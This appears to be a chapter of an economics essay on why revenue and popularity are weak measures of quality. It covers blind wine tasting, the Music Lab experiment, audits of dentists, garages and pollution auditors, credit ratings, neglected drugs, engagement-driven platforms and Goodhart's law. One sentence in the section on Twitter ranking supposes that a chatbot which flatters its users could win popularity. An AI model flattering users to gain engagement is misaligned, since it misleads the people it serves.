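Blind tasting removes the influence of price on how people rate a wine. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Robin Goldstein and colleagues (2008) collected more than 6,000 ratings of wines costing $1.65 to $150 a bottle from people who did not know what they were drinking or what it cost. On average, people liked the expensive wines slightly less. For a wine costing ten times as much as another, the estimated rating was about 4 points lower on a 100-point scale among untrained drinkers and about 7 points higher among people with wine training, although the second estimate is less certain. Expensive wine may therefore be better by the standards of trained tasters, but most people who buy it for its taste would enjoy a cheaper bottle just as much.

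### How popularity can create a hit

Buyers who can't judge quality often look at what other people have bought. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). Their website, Music Lab, let 14,341 visitors listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked for free.

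Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world had the same songs and started with no downloads. If popularity depended only on what people liked, the eight worlds should have ended up with similar charts.

The charts differed considerably between worlds. The researchers ranked the songs' appeal by their downloads among visitors who saw no download counts. "Lockdown", by 52metro, ranked 26th, but it came first in one world and 40th in another. Watts later wrote that a song in the top five for appeal had only a 50% chance of reaching the top five in a given world. Popular songs also led the rest by more when visitors could see download counts, especially if the site listed songs in order of downloads.

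Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts showed visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' popularity. Most songs that falsely appeared popular then became more popular, but the very best songs gradually recovered. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs overall, which suggests that some noticed the top-ranked songs were not very good.

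The downloads were free, and people may choose more carefully when they have to pay. But paying customers also consult bestseller lists, and a publisher or record company can see only how well a title sold, not how it would have sold with different early buyers. The experiment also measured how much a song appealed to listeners, not how good a competent judge would consider it. The difference may matter little for songs but could matter a great deal for a medical textbook.

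### Can money buy expertise?

John Wentworth's essay *What Money Cannot Buy* applies the problem to hiring experts. Louis XV died of smallpox in May 1774, although he could afford the most respected doctors in Europe. That year an English farmer, Benjamin Jesty, protected his wife and two children from the disease by scratching their arms and infecting them with cowpox. Dairy farmers knew that people who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox. The king could have offered a huge reward for a way to protect himself, but he could not have told Jesty from the faith healers and quacks who would also have applied. His own doctors would probably have told him to ignore Jesty.

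A higher fee attracts frauds as well as experts. In a hypothetical example, a fee of $1,000 brings 10 experts and 90 frauds, while a fee of $10,000 brings 15 experts and 285 frauds. If the buyer picks at random, the higher fee reduces the chance of getting an expert from 10% to 5%. Wentworth adds that the buyer can't solve this by paying someone to teach him the subject, because frauds offer lessons too. In a later essay, *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, he gives the example of Jeff Bezos, who can buy almost anything but not a cure for cancer. Some way of spending a billion dollars might produce one within five years, but Bezos doesn't know what it is.

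The buyer can do better than picking at random. Wentworth recommends reading a few competing views, considering what each supposed expert stands to gain, and trying the work oneself. He warns that these methods will not reliably separate the best experts from average ones, but even weak tests can help a lot. Suppose a test passes 90% of real experts and 20% of the others. Of the 100 people who applied for $1,000, 9 experts and 18 others would pass, so the chance of picking an expert rises from 10% to 33%. A second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 69%.

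Buyers can also use track records, guarantees and intermediaries, each of which works better for some kinds of work than for others.

Track records help when results are frequent and easy to see. They could have helped the king, because anyone could have counted how many milkmaids caught smallpox, but it was harder to know that cowpox deserved a test when hundreds of other remedies did not. Track records are much less useful for judging advice on preventing a rare disaster, since most clients will avoid the disaster even if the advice is bad.

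Guarantees make the seller pay for failure. A roofer who must fix any leak for free loses money if his work is poor. This works only if the customer can recognise the failure and the roofer stays in business. A guarantee is worth little to someone buying a security review, a legal opinion or an AI-written report, because mistakes in these may go unnoticed for years. A prize for curing cancer works in a similar way, because the sponsor pays nothing if everyone fails, but researchers still need somebody to fund them before they succeed.

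Intermediaries choose on the buyer's behalf, as Akerlof's car dealer does. A patient may find it easier to judge a hospital with thousands of past patients than each of its surgeons. But she still has to trust the hospital to choose good surgeons even when worse ones would be cheaper.

### What happened when researchers posed as customers

Researchers can measure how often experts take advantage of customers if they send the experts a test customer whose needs are already known. In *Health Services as Credence Goods* (2020), Felix Gottschalk, Wanda Mimra and Christian Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists in Zurich. More than a quarter recommended treatment anyway. Dentists with shorter waiting times did so more often, which suggests that some were trying to fill empty appointments. Expensive dentists were not significantly more or less likely to recommend treatment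 than cheap ones, so patients could not have avoided the problem by paying more.

Henry Schneider took a car with known faults to 40 garages for *Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (2012). Most garages missed at least one fault that needed repair, and about a quarter recommended unnecessary work. At some garages he appeared to be a likely repeat customer, and at others he said he was about to move away. The prospect of future business reduced the diagnosis fee but did not noticeably improve the diagnosis. Klein and Leffler's reasoning predicts this result when the customer has little chance of discovering bad work. The result also suggests that some mechanics were not very good, a problem that better incentives might not fix quickly.

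Sellers can exploit what a customer doesn't know. For *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2013), Loukas Balafoutas, Adrian Beck and colleagues had testers take 348 taxi rides in Athens, posing as locals, Greeks from another city or foreigners. Drivers took longer detours with passengers who seemed not to know the city. They were also about 15 percentage points more likely to overcharge passengers who seemed not to know the local fares, for example by inventing surcharges. A foreigner could thus pay more than a local for a worse ride, because the driver expected to get away with it.

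Another experiment tested whether repair shops charge more when an insurer pays the bill. Rudolf Kerschbamer, Daniel Neururer and Matthias Sutter took computers with the same simple fault to shops in Austria. *Insurance Coverage of Customers Induces Dishonesty of Sellers in Markets for Credence Goods* (2016) reports that the average bill was about €70 when the tester didn't mention insurance and €129 when the tester said an insurer would pay. The higher bills included unnecessary parts and more hours of work. Measured by revenue, the insured repairs looked 84% more valuable, although the computers needed the same repair.

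### Why unreliable forecasts can cost more

A patient who doubts her dentist can pay for a second opinion. This protects her from a bad diagnosis, but it can also raise the price of unreliable advice. Miklos Sarvary and Philip Parker developed the theory in 1997, and Christen and Sarvary tested it in *Competitive Pricing of Information* (2007).

The reasoning starts from the fact that a second forecast adds more when the first is unreliable. Suppose a company would pay these amounts for forecasts of next year's demand:

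| | One forecast | Two forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 250 | 270 |
| Unreliable | 20 | 300 |

Two sellers offer each type of forecast. If the company already has one reliable forecast, it would pay only 20 more for another, so competition drives both prices down to 20. The company can't act on one unreliable forecast alone, but it values two highly because it has a lot to lose if it misjudges a volatile market. The sellers of unreliable forecasts therefore don't need to undercut each other and can charge 150 each, more than seven times the price of a reliable forecast.

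Christen and Sarvary tested this in a business simulation used to teach MBA students. Twenty student teams ran companies that needed forecasts of market size, and another ten set the forecasts' prices. Forecasts were typically off by 5% in reliable markets and by 18% in unreliable ones. The researchers did not tell anyone which type of market they were in, but everyone could see five past forecasts from each seller alongside the actual results. The students' grades depended partly on their profits.

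Prices started close together and then diverged. In the last three rounds that the researchers analysed, unreliable forecasts sold for 136.5 units of the game's currency on average, and reliable ones for 38.9. In a further experiment, the researchers kept the forecasts unreliable and changed the number of sellers:

| Sellers available to each buyer | Average price of an unreliable forecast |
|---|---|
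| 1 | 43.2 |
| 2 or 3 | 136.5 |
| 5 | 34.0 |

This also fits the theory. A single unreliable forecast is not worth much, so a monopolist can't charge a high price for it. With five sellers, a buyer who wants two forecasts can choose the two cheapest, so the sellers have to compete again.

The experiment is strong evidence that the mechanism can work, and Christen and Sarvary got similar results when they repeated the main comparison with different students. But it compared markets whose sellers were all equally reliable, so it does not show that the worst forecaster in a market will charge the most. In the theory, a seller who is much better than the others usually drives them out. Comparing prices between fields is riskier, because expensive forecasts may only mean that a subject is hard to predict.

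There is less evidence from real markets. Christen and Sarvary cite a 1997 magazine survey of more than 300 executives who bought reports on the technology industry. The executives thought the reports were expensive and unreliable, and many bought them from several firms. The research company Forrester said that 90% of its clients also used its competitor Gartner. This looks like the pattern in the experiment, but the survey did not include a market with reliable reports for comparison.

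### Who pays the person who checks?

Buyers who can't judge quality often rely on someone who can, but the seller may be paying for that judgement. Credit rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the large American agencies began to charge the companies and banks whose debt they were rating.

Rating agencies did not all start charging issuers at the same time, so their ratings could be compared. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, looked at bonds that both Moody's and Standard & Poor's had rated. While Moody's charged issuers and Standard & Poor's still charged investors, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. They rose only for bonds whose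 issuers it had more reason to please, such as those likely to pay larger fees.

Issuers can also get inflated ratings from honest agencies by shopping around. Suppose three agencies each independently have a 20% chance of mistakenly giving a risky security the top rating. If the issuer can see all three opinions and publish only the best, the chance of a top rating is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp argued in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that this problem gets worse as securities become more complex, because the agencies' opinions differ more.

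Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages into securities that few investors could assess for themselves. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Downgrades alone do not prove that issuers' fees distorted the ratings, since many people whom issuers did not pay also failed to foresee the fall in house prices. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang, 2012) found more specific evidence in a study of 916 collateralised debt obligations, a complex type of security. A leading agency often rated more of a security AAA than its main model supported. The securities that benefited most from these adjustments later suffered the worst downgrades.

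An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a way to make such checks more honest. Certain factories there had to have their pollution audited every year, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories. They made four changes:

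- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent other inspectors to repeat some of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates such as soot and dust. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they were making up numbers that would pass. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard.

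The four changes were made together, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. But auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply the result of using more honest firms.

Under the old system, auditors sold factories the reports they wanted, which were ones that would satisfy the regulator, so the factories were not being cheated. An auditor's revenue could therefore show that it served its customers well, even though its reports were useless to the people breathing the air. Under the new system, factories also reduced their pollution, with the largest cuts at those that had polluted most.

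## What does revenue leave out when buyers know what they are buying?

The factories in Gujarat got the audit reports they wanted, but the auditors' fees did not reflect the harm to the people who breathed the smoke. Even when every buyer is well informed, revenue can therefore overstate the benefit of what is sold, as it did here, or greatly understate it.

### Value that sellers cannot capture

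The sellers of Product A received only a tenth of what it was worth to its buyers. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus estimated how much of the value of new technology innovators keep across a whole economy. He compared productivity growth with Schumpeterian profits, which are what firms earn from innovation beyond a normal return on their investment. If innovators kept most of the gains, these profits should be large when productivity grows quickly. Using data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains. Most of the rest went to consumers.

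He reached this figure by estimating that innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first, and that this share shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up. Suppose a new process saves $100 million every year from now on. Its inventor earns $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million in the tenth. At a discount rate of 9%, these earnings are worth about $24 million today, while the savings are worth about $1.1 billion.

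The estimate is rough because productivity also grows through publicly funded research and what workers learn on the job, much of which nobody was trying to sell. Revenue can also rank innovations in the wrong order, not because the average innovator keeps a low share of the value but because the shares vary widely. An innovation worth $10 billion whose inventor keeps 1% earns $100 million, half as much as one worth $1 billion whose inventor keeps 20%.

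Revenue reflects little of the value of basic research. Any number of people can use a theorem without using it up, and its discoverer can't easily stop them. Information is also hard to sell because, as Kenneth Arrow noted in 1962, a buyer doesn't know what it is worth until she has it, and by then she no longer needs to pay. Patents help the inventor of a drug, but they don't cover theorems or laws of nature. A laboratory that makes a fundamental discovery may therefore earn nothing from it, which is one reason governments and charities pay for such work.

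### What poor patients can pay

Eflornithine treats sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal if untreated. American regulators approved it in 1990. The main alternative was melarsoprol, an arsenic-based drug that sometimes killed patients. According to *Treatment options for second-stage gambiense human African trypanosomiasis*, the manufacturer stopped making eflornithine in 1995, although *The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* gives the year as 1999. The medical charity MSF says the drug was unprofitable. In 2000 Bristol-Myers Squibb began selling the same compound in a cream for removing facial hair, at $54 a tube. After a public campaign, the original manufacturer agreed to donate eflornithine through the World Health Organization.

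The women who bought the cream may have been happy with it. The cream was a better business than the cure because its buyers had money and the patients did not. A patient who would give everything she owns to stay alive still adds little to a company's revenue if she owns little. Eflornithine had "orphan drug" status, which in the United States rewards companies for treating rare diseases. Part of the reward is the exclusive right to sell the drug for some years, which is worth little when the patients can't pay.

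*Profits First, Health Second* compares what drug companies spent on research in 2021:

| | Neglected tropical diseases | Orphan diseases |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | about 1 billion | 263–446 million |
| Companies' research spending | $580 million | $35.3 billion |
| Spending per person affected | $0.58 | about $100 |

The number of patients cannot explain this gap, though rewards for orphan drugs and differences in scientific difficulty may explain some of it. The same pattern appears in finished products. *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* reports that neglected diseases accounted for 10.5% of the world's disease burden in 2000–2011 but only 37 of 850 new products, or about 4%. Four of the 37 were new chemical compounds.

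Research that nobody sells to patients is also poorly matched to need. *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts* found that rich countries produce close to 80% of health research papers but bear 10% of the disease burden. Because rich countries also fund most grants, removing the profit motive would not be enough to direct research to the greatest need.

### Paying for a market that does not exist

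An *advance market commitment* is meant to supply the missing demand. Donors promise to top up the price of a future vaccine if it meets a technical standard and the maker agrees to sell it cheaply in poor countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the first one, which they helped design. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries.

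Under a simple subsidy per dose, a company with no competitors could have built a small factory and still collected the whole $1.5 billion, only more slowly. The scheme therefore tied the money to capacity. A firm that promised to supply a given share of the 200 million doses needed each year secured the same share of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which entitled each of them to 15%, or $225 million. They also had to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. The US government was recently paying $137 a dose, about 39 times as much, although the vaccine is at least as useful to a child in a country where the disease kills more people.

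By 2020 more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. The number of those lives saved by the commitment is harder to estimate. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and others that covered the developing world's strains were in late trials. The scheme therefore tested whether firms would build enough capacity, and provides little evidence that such a promise can lead to an invention.

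Kremer and colleagues admit that nobody knows what would have happened without the advance commitment. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which donors bought for poor countries over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in those countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. At the slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. This is only one comparison, between vaccines for different diseases, and *Unjournal Evals*, a post about an outside evaluation of the paper, notes that the estimates rest on rough calculations. But the vaccine improved health so cheaply that the commitment would have been worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up delivery.

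### Costs to people outside the sale

Revenue understates poor patients' needs and leaves out harm to neighbours. A power station's customers pay for its coal and its workers' wages, but not for the asthma of people who live downwind. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (2011), Nicholas Muller, Robert Mendelsohn and Nordhaus estimated the damage each American industry did through air pollution and compared it with the industry's *value added*, which is its revenue minus what it spends on materials and services from other firms. For coal-fired power stations, the damage was between 0.8 and 5.6 times the value added, depending on the assumptions.

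These figures show that an industry can look productive in its accounts mainly because other people bear some of the damage it does. The country may still have been better off with coal power, because value added leaves out consumer surplus, and electricity is worth much more to most households than they pay for it. Sewage treatment also did more damage than its value added, yet few people would want to live without it.

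### When the payer is not the user

People who trust buyers' judgement assume that the person who pays is the person with the problem. Medical insurance deliberately separates the two to protect people from bills they could not afford. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which began in 1974, researchers randomly assigned American families to insurance plans. Willard Manning and colleagues reported in 1987 that people with free care had medical bills 45% higher than people who had to pay 95% of the cost up to an annual limit. Free care did not noticeably improve the average participant's health, although it helped some groups, including poor people with high blood pressure. Much of the extra revenue that doctors and hospitals received therefore seems to have come from care that did little to improve health.

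Companies have a similar problem when managers buy software for other people to use. Suppose a manager chooses an expense claims program that costs $20,000 a year less than a better one but wastes ten minutes a week for each of 200 employees. Over 48 weeks they lose 1,600 hours, which at $40 an hour costs the company $64,000, more than three times what the manager saved. The company pays for the lost hours, so it has a reason to find out about them. But they are harder to notice than the saving, because they are spread across 200 people's working days while the $20,000 is a single line in the manager's budget.

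When advertising funds a service, the people who pay for it are not the people who use it. Most social media is free to use, and the platforms sell users' attention to advertisers. Advertisers may pay far more to reach readers of a helpful article about choosing a mortgage than readers of one about coping with bereavement, whichever article readers value more. A platform funded this way has to keep people watching, so how well its revenue reflects quality depends partly on whether people watch what they want to watch.

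### Watching more than one wants to

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of online platforms with the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want another bowl, or may wish the host would take the chips away. In the model, the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it can observe only how long they stay.

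In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. After each item, such as a video, the impulsive side continues automatically to the next one with probability *p*. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to continue. It wants a certain number of items, *N* on average, and gains nothing from items beyond that number. Each item takes time that the user could have spent elsewhere.

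Once the thoughtful side has had enough, the user watches another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average before getting away. If each wanted item is worth *v* and each item costs *w* in lost time, the average benefit of a visit is

*N*(*v* − *w*) − *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

With *v* = 3 and *w* = 1, some possible platforms compare as follows:

| Platform | *p* | Items wanted | Unwanted items | Total | Benefit to user |
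|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10 | 1 | 11 | 19 |
| More gripping | 90% | 10 | 9 | 19 | 11 |
| Very gripping | 95% | 10 | 19 | 29 | 1 |
| More worthwhile | 50% | 20 | 1 | 21 | 39 |

The more gripping version and the more worthwhile version each keep people about twice as long as the original, but the gripping one makes them worse off while the worthwhile one makes them much better off. If the platform shows one advertisement per item, the very gripping version earns the most, although its users gain almost nothing. At *p* = 96%, a visit would last 34 items on average and leave the user worse off by 4. The user's thoughtful side foresees this, so the user never opens the app. Engagement can therefore keep rising until users suddenly quit, which fits cases where heavy users delete their accounts.

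The model doesn't show how often this happens. It also assumes that the thoughtful side's wishes are the ones that count. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, provides some direct evidence. The researchers gave people a tool for limiting their future screen time, and those people cut their use substantially. From this and other results, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

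In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

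On average, people slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm had chosen, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the newest political tweets, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ones it chose were much angrier. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement-based ranking. The difference in preference is fairly small, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Still, engagement seems to have been a weak measure of what users said they wanted overall, and a misleading one for political tweets. A chatbot that flatters its users could be popular for similar reasons.

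### Buying because everyone else does

People can also regret that a product exists without regretting their own decision to use it. A student might wish that nobody used Instagram but keep an account because her friends make all their plans there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this with American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025).

The researchers asked for the smallest payment that a student would accept to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else carried on. They would later make a randomly chosen offer, but only to students whose answers implied that they would accept it. A student who exaggerated might miss an offer she would have liked, so she had a reason to tell the truth. The students then considered leaving when others at their university had also been asked to leave. Finally, they said how much they would pay, or want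 to be paid, for every participating student to leave together. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give these averages:

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users want for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users want when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| The same amount with non-users included | $43 | $9 |

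The usual measure of consumer surplus would credit TikTok with $55 of benefit per user, because it compares using TikTok with being left out. But the average user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had it. Being the only one without it would leave that user $79 worse off (24 + 55), so users stay. If TikTok charged $20 for the four weeks, the average user would be willing to pay and would end up $44 worse off than if the app did not exist. The company could also increase demand by making non-users worse off, for instance by hiding comments from people without an account.

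To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or doubted that a mass departure would happen, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps, and people put a large positive value on everyone keeping those. Students thought there was about a 45% chance that the Instagram departure would go ahead, and those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. Users who wished a platform did not exist most often said they stayed on it because they feared missing out.

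The evidence is weaker for Instagram, where the average was only $6 and 46% of users put a negative value on the platform, compared with 60% for TikTok. The ranking was reversed when users were asked more simply whether they would prefer a world without the platform, with 57% of Instagram users but only 33% of TikTok users saying yes. The answers need not match, because leaving an app for a month with one's classmates is different from abolishing it, but the reversal is a reason for some caution about the exact sums. The participants were all students, and some of the researchers have founded a company that organises breaks from social media.

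### Who would judge better than the buyers?

Defenders of markets can reply that anyone who overrides buyers' choices claims to know better than the buyers do, and may be ignorant or have something to gain. Mises would not let outsiders question what satisfies a consumer. The danger is real even when the aim is good, as in the vaccine scheme, where Kremer and colleagues warn that firms may lobby for technical standards that their own product meets and their rivals' products don't. Firms with an almost finished vaccine have the most reason to lobby, so donors may neglect diseases where a new vaccine would do more good.

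The reply is most convincing when critics claim to know what people would want on reflection. An outsider can't easily tell which hour of videos a user will regret. Even asking users has drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed contained less anger, but mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Tools that let people set their own limits avoid much of this difficulty because users decide for themselves what they want.

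The reply is much weaker when the people affected never had a choice. Charging a power station for its smoke makes its customers pay for damage that its neighbours already bear, without disputing what the electricity is worth to those customers. Somebody still has to estimate the damage, and the highest estimate for coal power was seven times the lowest. But ignoring the damage amounts to estimating it at zero, which is further from the truth than either figure.

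A mother who can't afford a vaccine has not decided against it, so a donor who pays for it isn't overriding her choice. Donors may still choose the wrong vaccine. For products still far from the market, Kremer and colleagues recommend that the receiving countries pay part of the price, so that donors don't waste money on something that meets the technical standard but nobody wants.

When the payer is not the user, the payer is often the wrong person to judge the product. Employees who file expense claims, for example, know more about the software than the manager who bought it. Having users pay for themselves helps less in medical care. In the RAND experiment, people who had to pay cut back on effective treatment about as much as on ineffective treatment, so they had a financial reason to choose carefully but still lacked the knowledge to do it.

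The students judged social media for themselves, and many were willing to give up money to act on that judgement. But 40% of TikTok users did not put a negative value on the app, and closing it would override their choice for the sake of the others. Bursztyn and colleagues doubt that broad restrictions on adults make sense. They prefer narrower rules against features that mainly make people worse off for not using the app, which would leave it available to those who like it.

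## Why does a measure get worse when people aim at it?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform could nearly double its viewing time by making its app more gripping, while leaving its users worse off. Viewing time might have been a fair guide to which apps people liked if nobody had been trying to raise it. Economists and social scientists noticed this problem with other measures long before apps existed, and usually call it Goodhart's law.

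### Where the law comes from

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his remark that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might find that prices have risen in step with one measure of the money supply. If it then restricts that kind of money, banks and their customers may switch to other kinds, and the measure then stops tracking prices.

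The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a related claim, which Manheim and Garrabrant note may predate Goodhart's. He warned that the more people rely on a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor. This goes further than Goodhart's remark. If teachers drill their pupils for a test, the scores become a poor guide to learning, and the pupils may also learn less.

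The best-known wording of this idea is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, while *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the modern version to a 1996 chapter by Keith Hoskin. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) discusses the growing number of official reviews of British universities. She observed that these reviews dealt less with students' education than with each university's arrangements for providing it.

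### Four ways the link can break

Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a proxy and the goal it stands for. They describe four ways this can happen, all of which can affect revenue.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Revenue depends on luck as well as quality, so a publisher who signs the year's bestselling writers is partly selecting for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.

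*Extremal Goodhart* happens when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. On a high street, the cafés with higher revenue may well have better food. But the café with the highest revenue in the country might be in an airport, where travellers have few alternatives. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind is stronger than it was built to measure.

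*Causal Goodhart* happens when people act on a correlation without understanding its cause. A software company's best products might also earn the most because its experienced teams are good at both building software and explaining it to customers. If the company doubles its sales staff, revenue may rise, but the software will be no better.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, someone else distorts the measure in pursuit of their own goals. An author who knows that readers trust the bestseller list can buy thousands of copies of his own book to get onto it. Sometimes the person doing the measuring creates the problem by offering a reward. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect the money the British paid for dead ones. Similarly, a sales manager who pays bonuses on revenue may find her staff booking orders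 that customers later cancel.

Noise and extremes can mislead someone who only chooses among existing products. Causal failures arise when someone intervenes to raise revenue, and adversarial failures arise when someone reacts to being measured. Several of these problems often occur together.

### How good is the top seller?

The effect of noise is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that each product's score, which might be based on its revenue, is its quality plus independent noise. The noise covers luck, advertising and everything else that affects sales. Both quality and noise follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. As Gao and colleagues show in a more general form,

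expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, the expected quality is half the score. A product that scores 4 probably got about 2 points from quality and 2 from luck.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and we pick the product with the highest score out of 1,000. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the top score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. The expected quality of that product is half its score, about 2.3, compared with about 3.2 for the product with the highest quality.

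The top scorer is still a very good product, better than about 99% of the others. Choosing from a larger market also helps, since the top scorer of a million products has an expected quality of about 3.4. But the correlation between score and quality falls from 0.71 across all products to only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scorers, because they all have high scores and differ mainly in luck. Revenue may therefore be a good way to find the top 1% but a poor way to rank the products within it.

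These figures assume a much stronger correlation than researchers have found between price and tested quality. With a correlation of 0.27, the top scorer out of 1,000 would have an expected quality of only 0.9.

Manheim and Garrabrant write that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure, while *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest kind to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". Both are right, because someone who halves every score will no longer expect too much of the winner but still can't tell which product is best. The correction changes her choice only if some scores are noisier than others. Suppose a first novel scores 4, but sales of first novels are erratic, with a noise variance of 3. Its expected quality is 4 × 1/(1 + 3) = 1. A book by an author with steady sales scores 3, with a noise variance of 0.5, so its expected quality is 3 × 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2, which makes it the better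 choice despite its lower score.

### Why rare strokes of luck do more damage

When the noise is normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected quality. This stops being true if the noise is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large values are rare, but much more common than under a normal distribution. For example, a song featured in a popular film might sell a hundred times as many copies as it otherwise would.

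The table compares two kinds of noise with the same variance. The heavy-tailed noise follows a rescaled *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, where doubling the size of a large stroke of luck makes it only about eight times rarer. Quality is normally distributed in both cases.

| Score | Expected quality, normal noise | Expected quality, heavy-tailed noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
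| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

With heavy-tailed noise, expected quality peaks at a score of about 3 and then falls. A product that scores 10 is more likely to be ordinary and extraordinarily lucky than extraordinarily good, because that much luck happens now and then, while that much quality almost never does. About one product in 1,000 would score above 6 in this market, so the bestseller might well be only a little better than average.

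Kwa and colleagues proved a general version of this. If noise is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of products above a threshold falls back to the average of all products as the threshold rises. If the noise instead has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, expected quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion and distinguishes a weak form of the law, where high scores merely overstate how well the goal is met, from a strong one, where the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scores.

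Which case applies to revenue depends on the market. Sales of books, songs and apps are probably closer to the heavy-tailed case, because early popularity leads to more popularity, as it did in the Music Lab experiment. A plumber can do only so many jobs a week, so luck can't multiply his revenue in the same way.

### What happens when producers divide their effort?

Noise makes revenue weaker evidence of quality but doesn't change the products. Paying people according to a measure may also change how they work. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the standard account. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to know why employers so often pay a fixed wage when economic theory seemed to favour paying for results.

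Holmstrom and Milgrom argued that most jobs involve several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Workers paid for each item they produce may neglect quality or wear out the machines. Critics of paying teachers by test scores similarly objected that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and writing to concentrate on the basic skills in the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography classes the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

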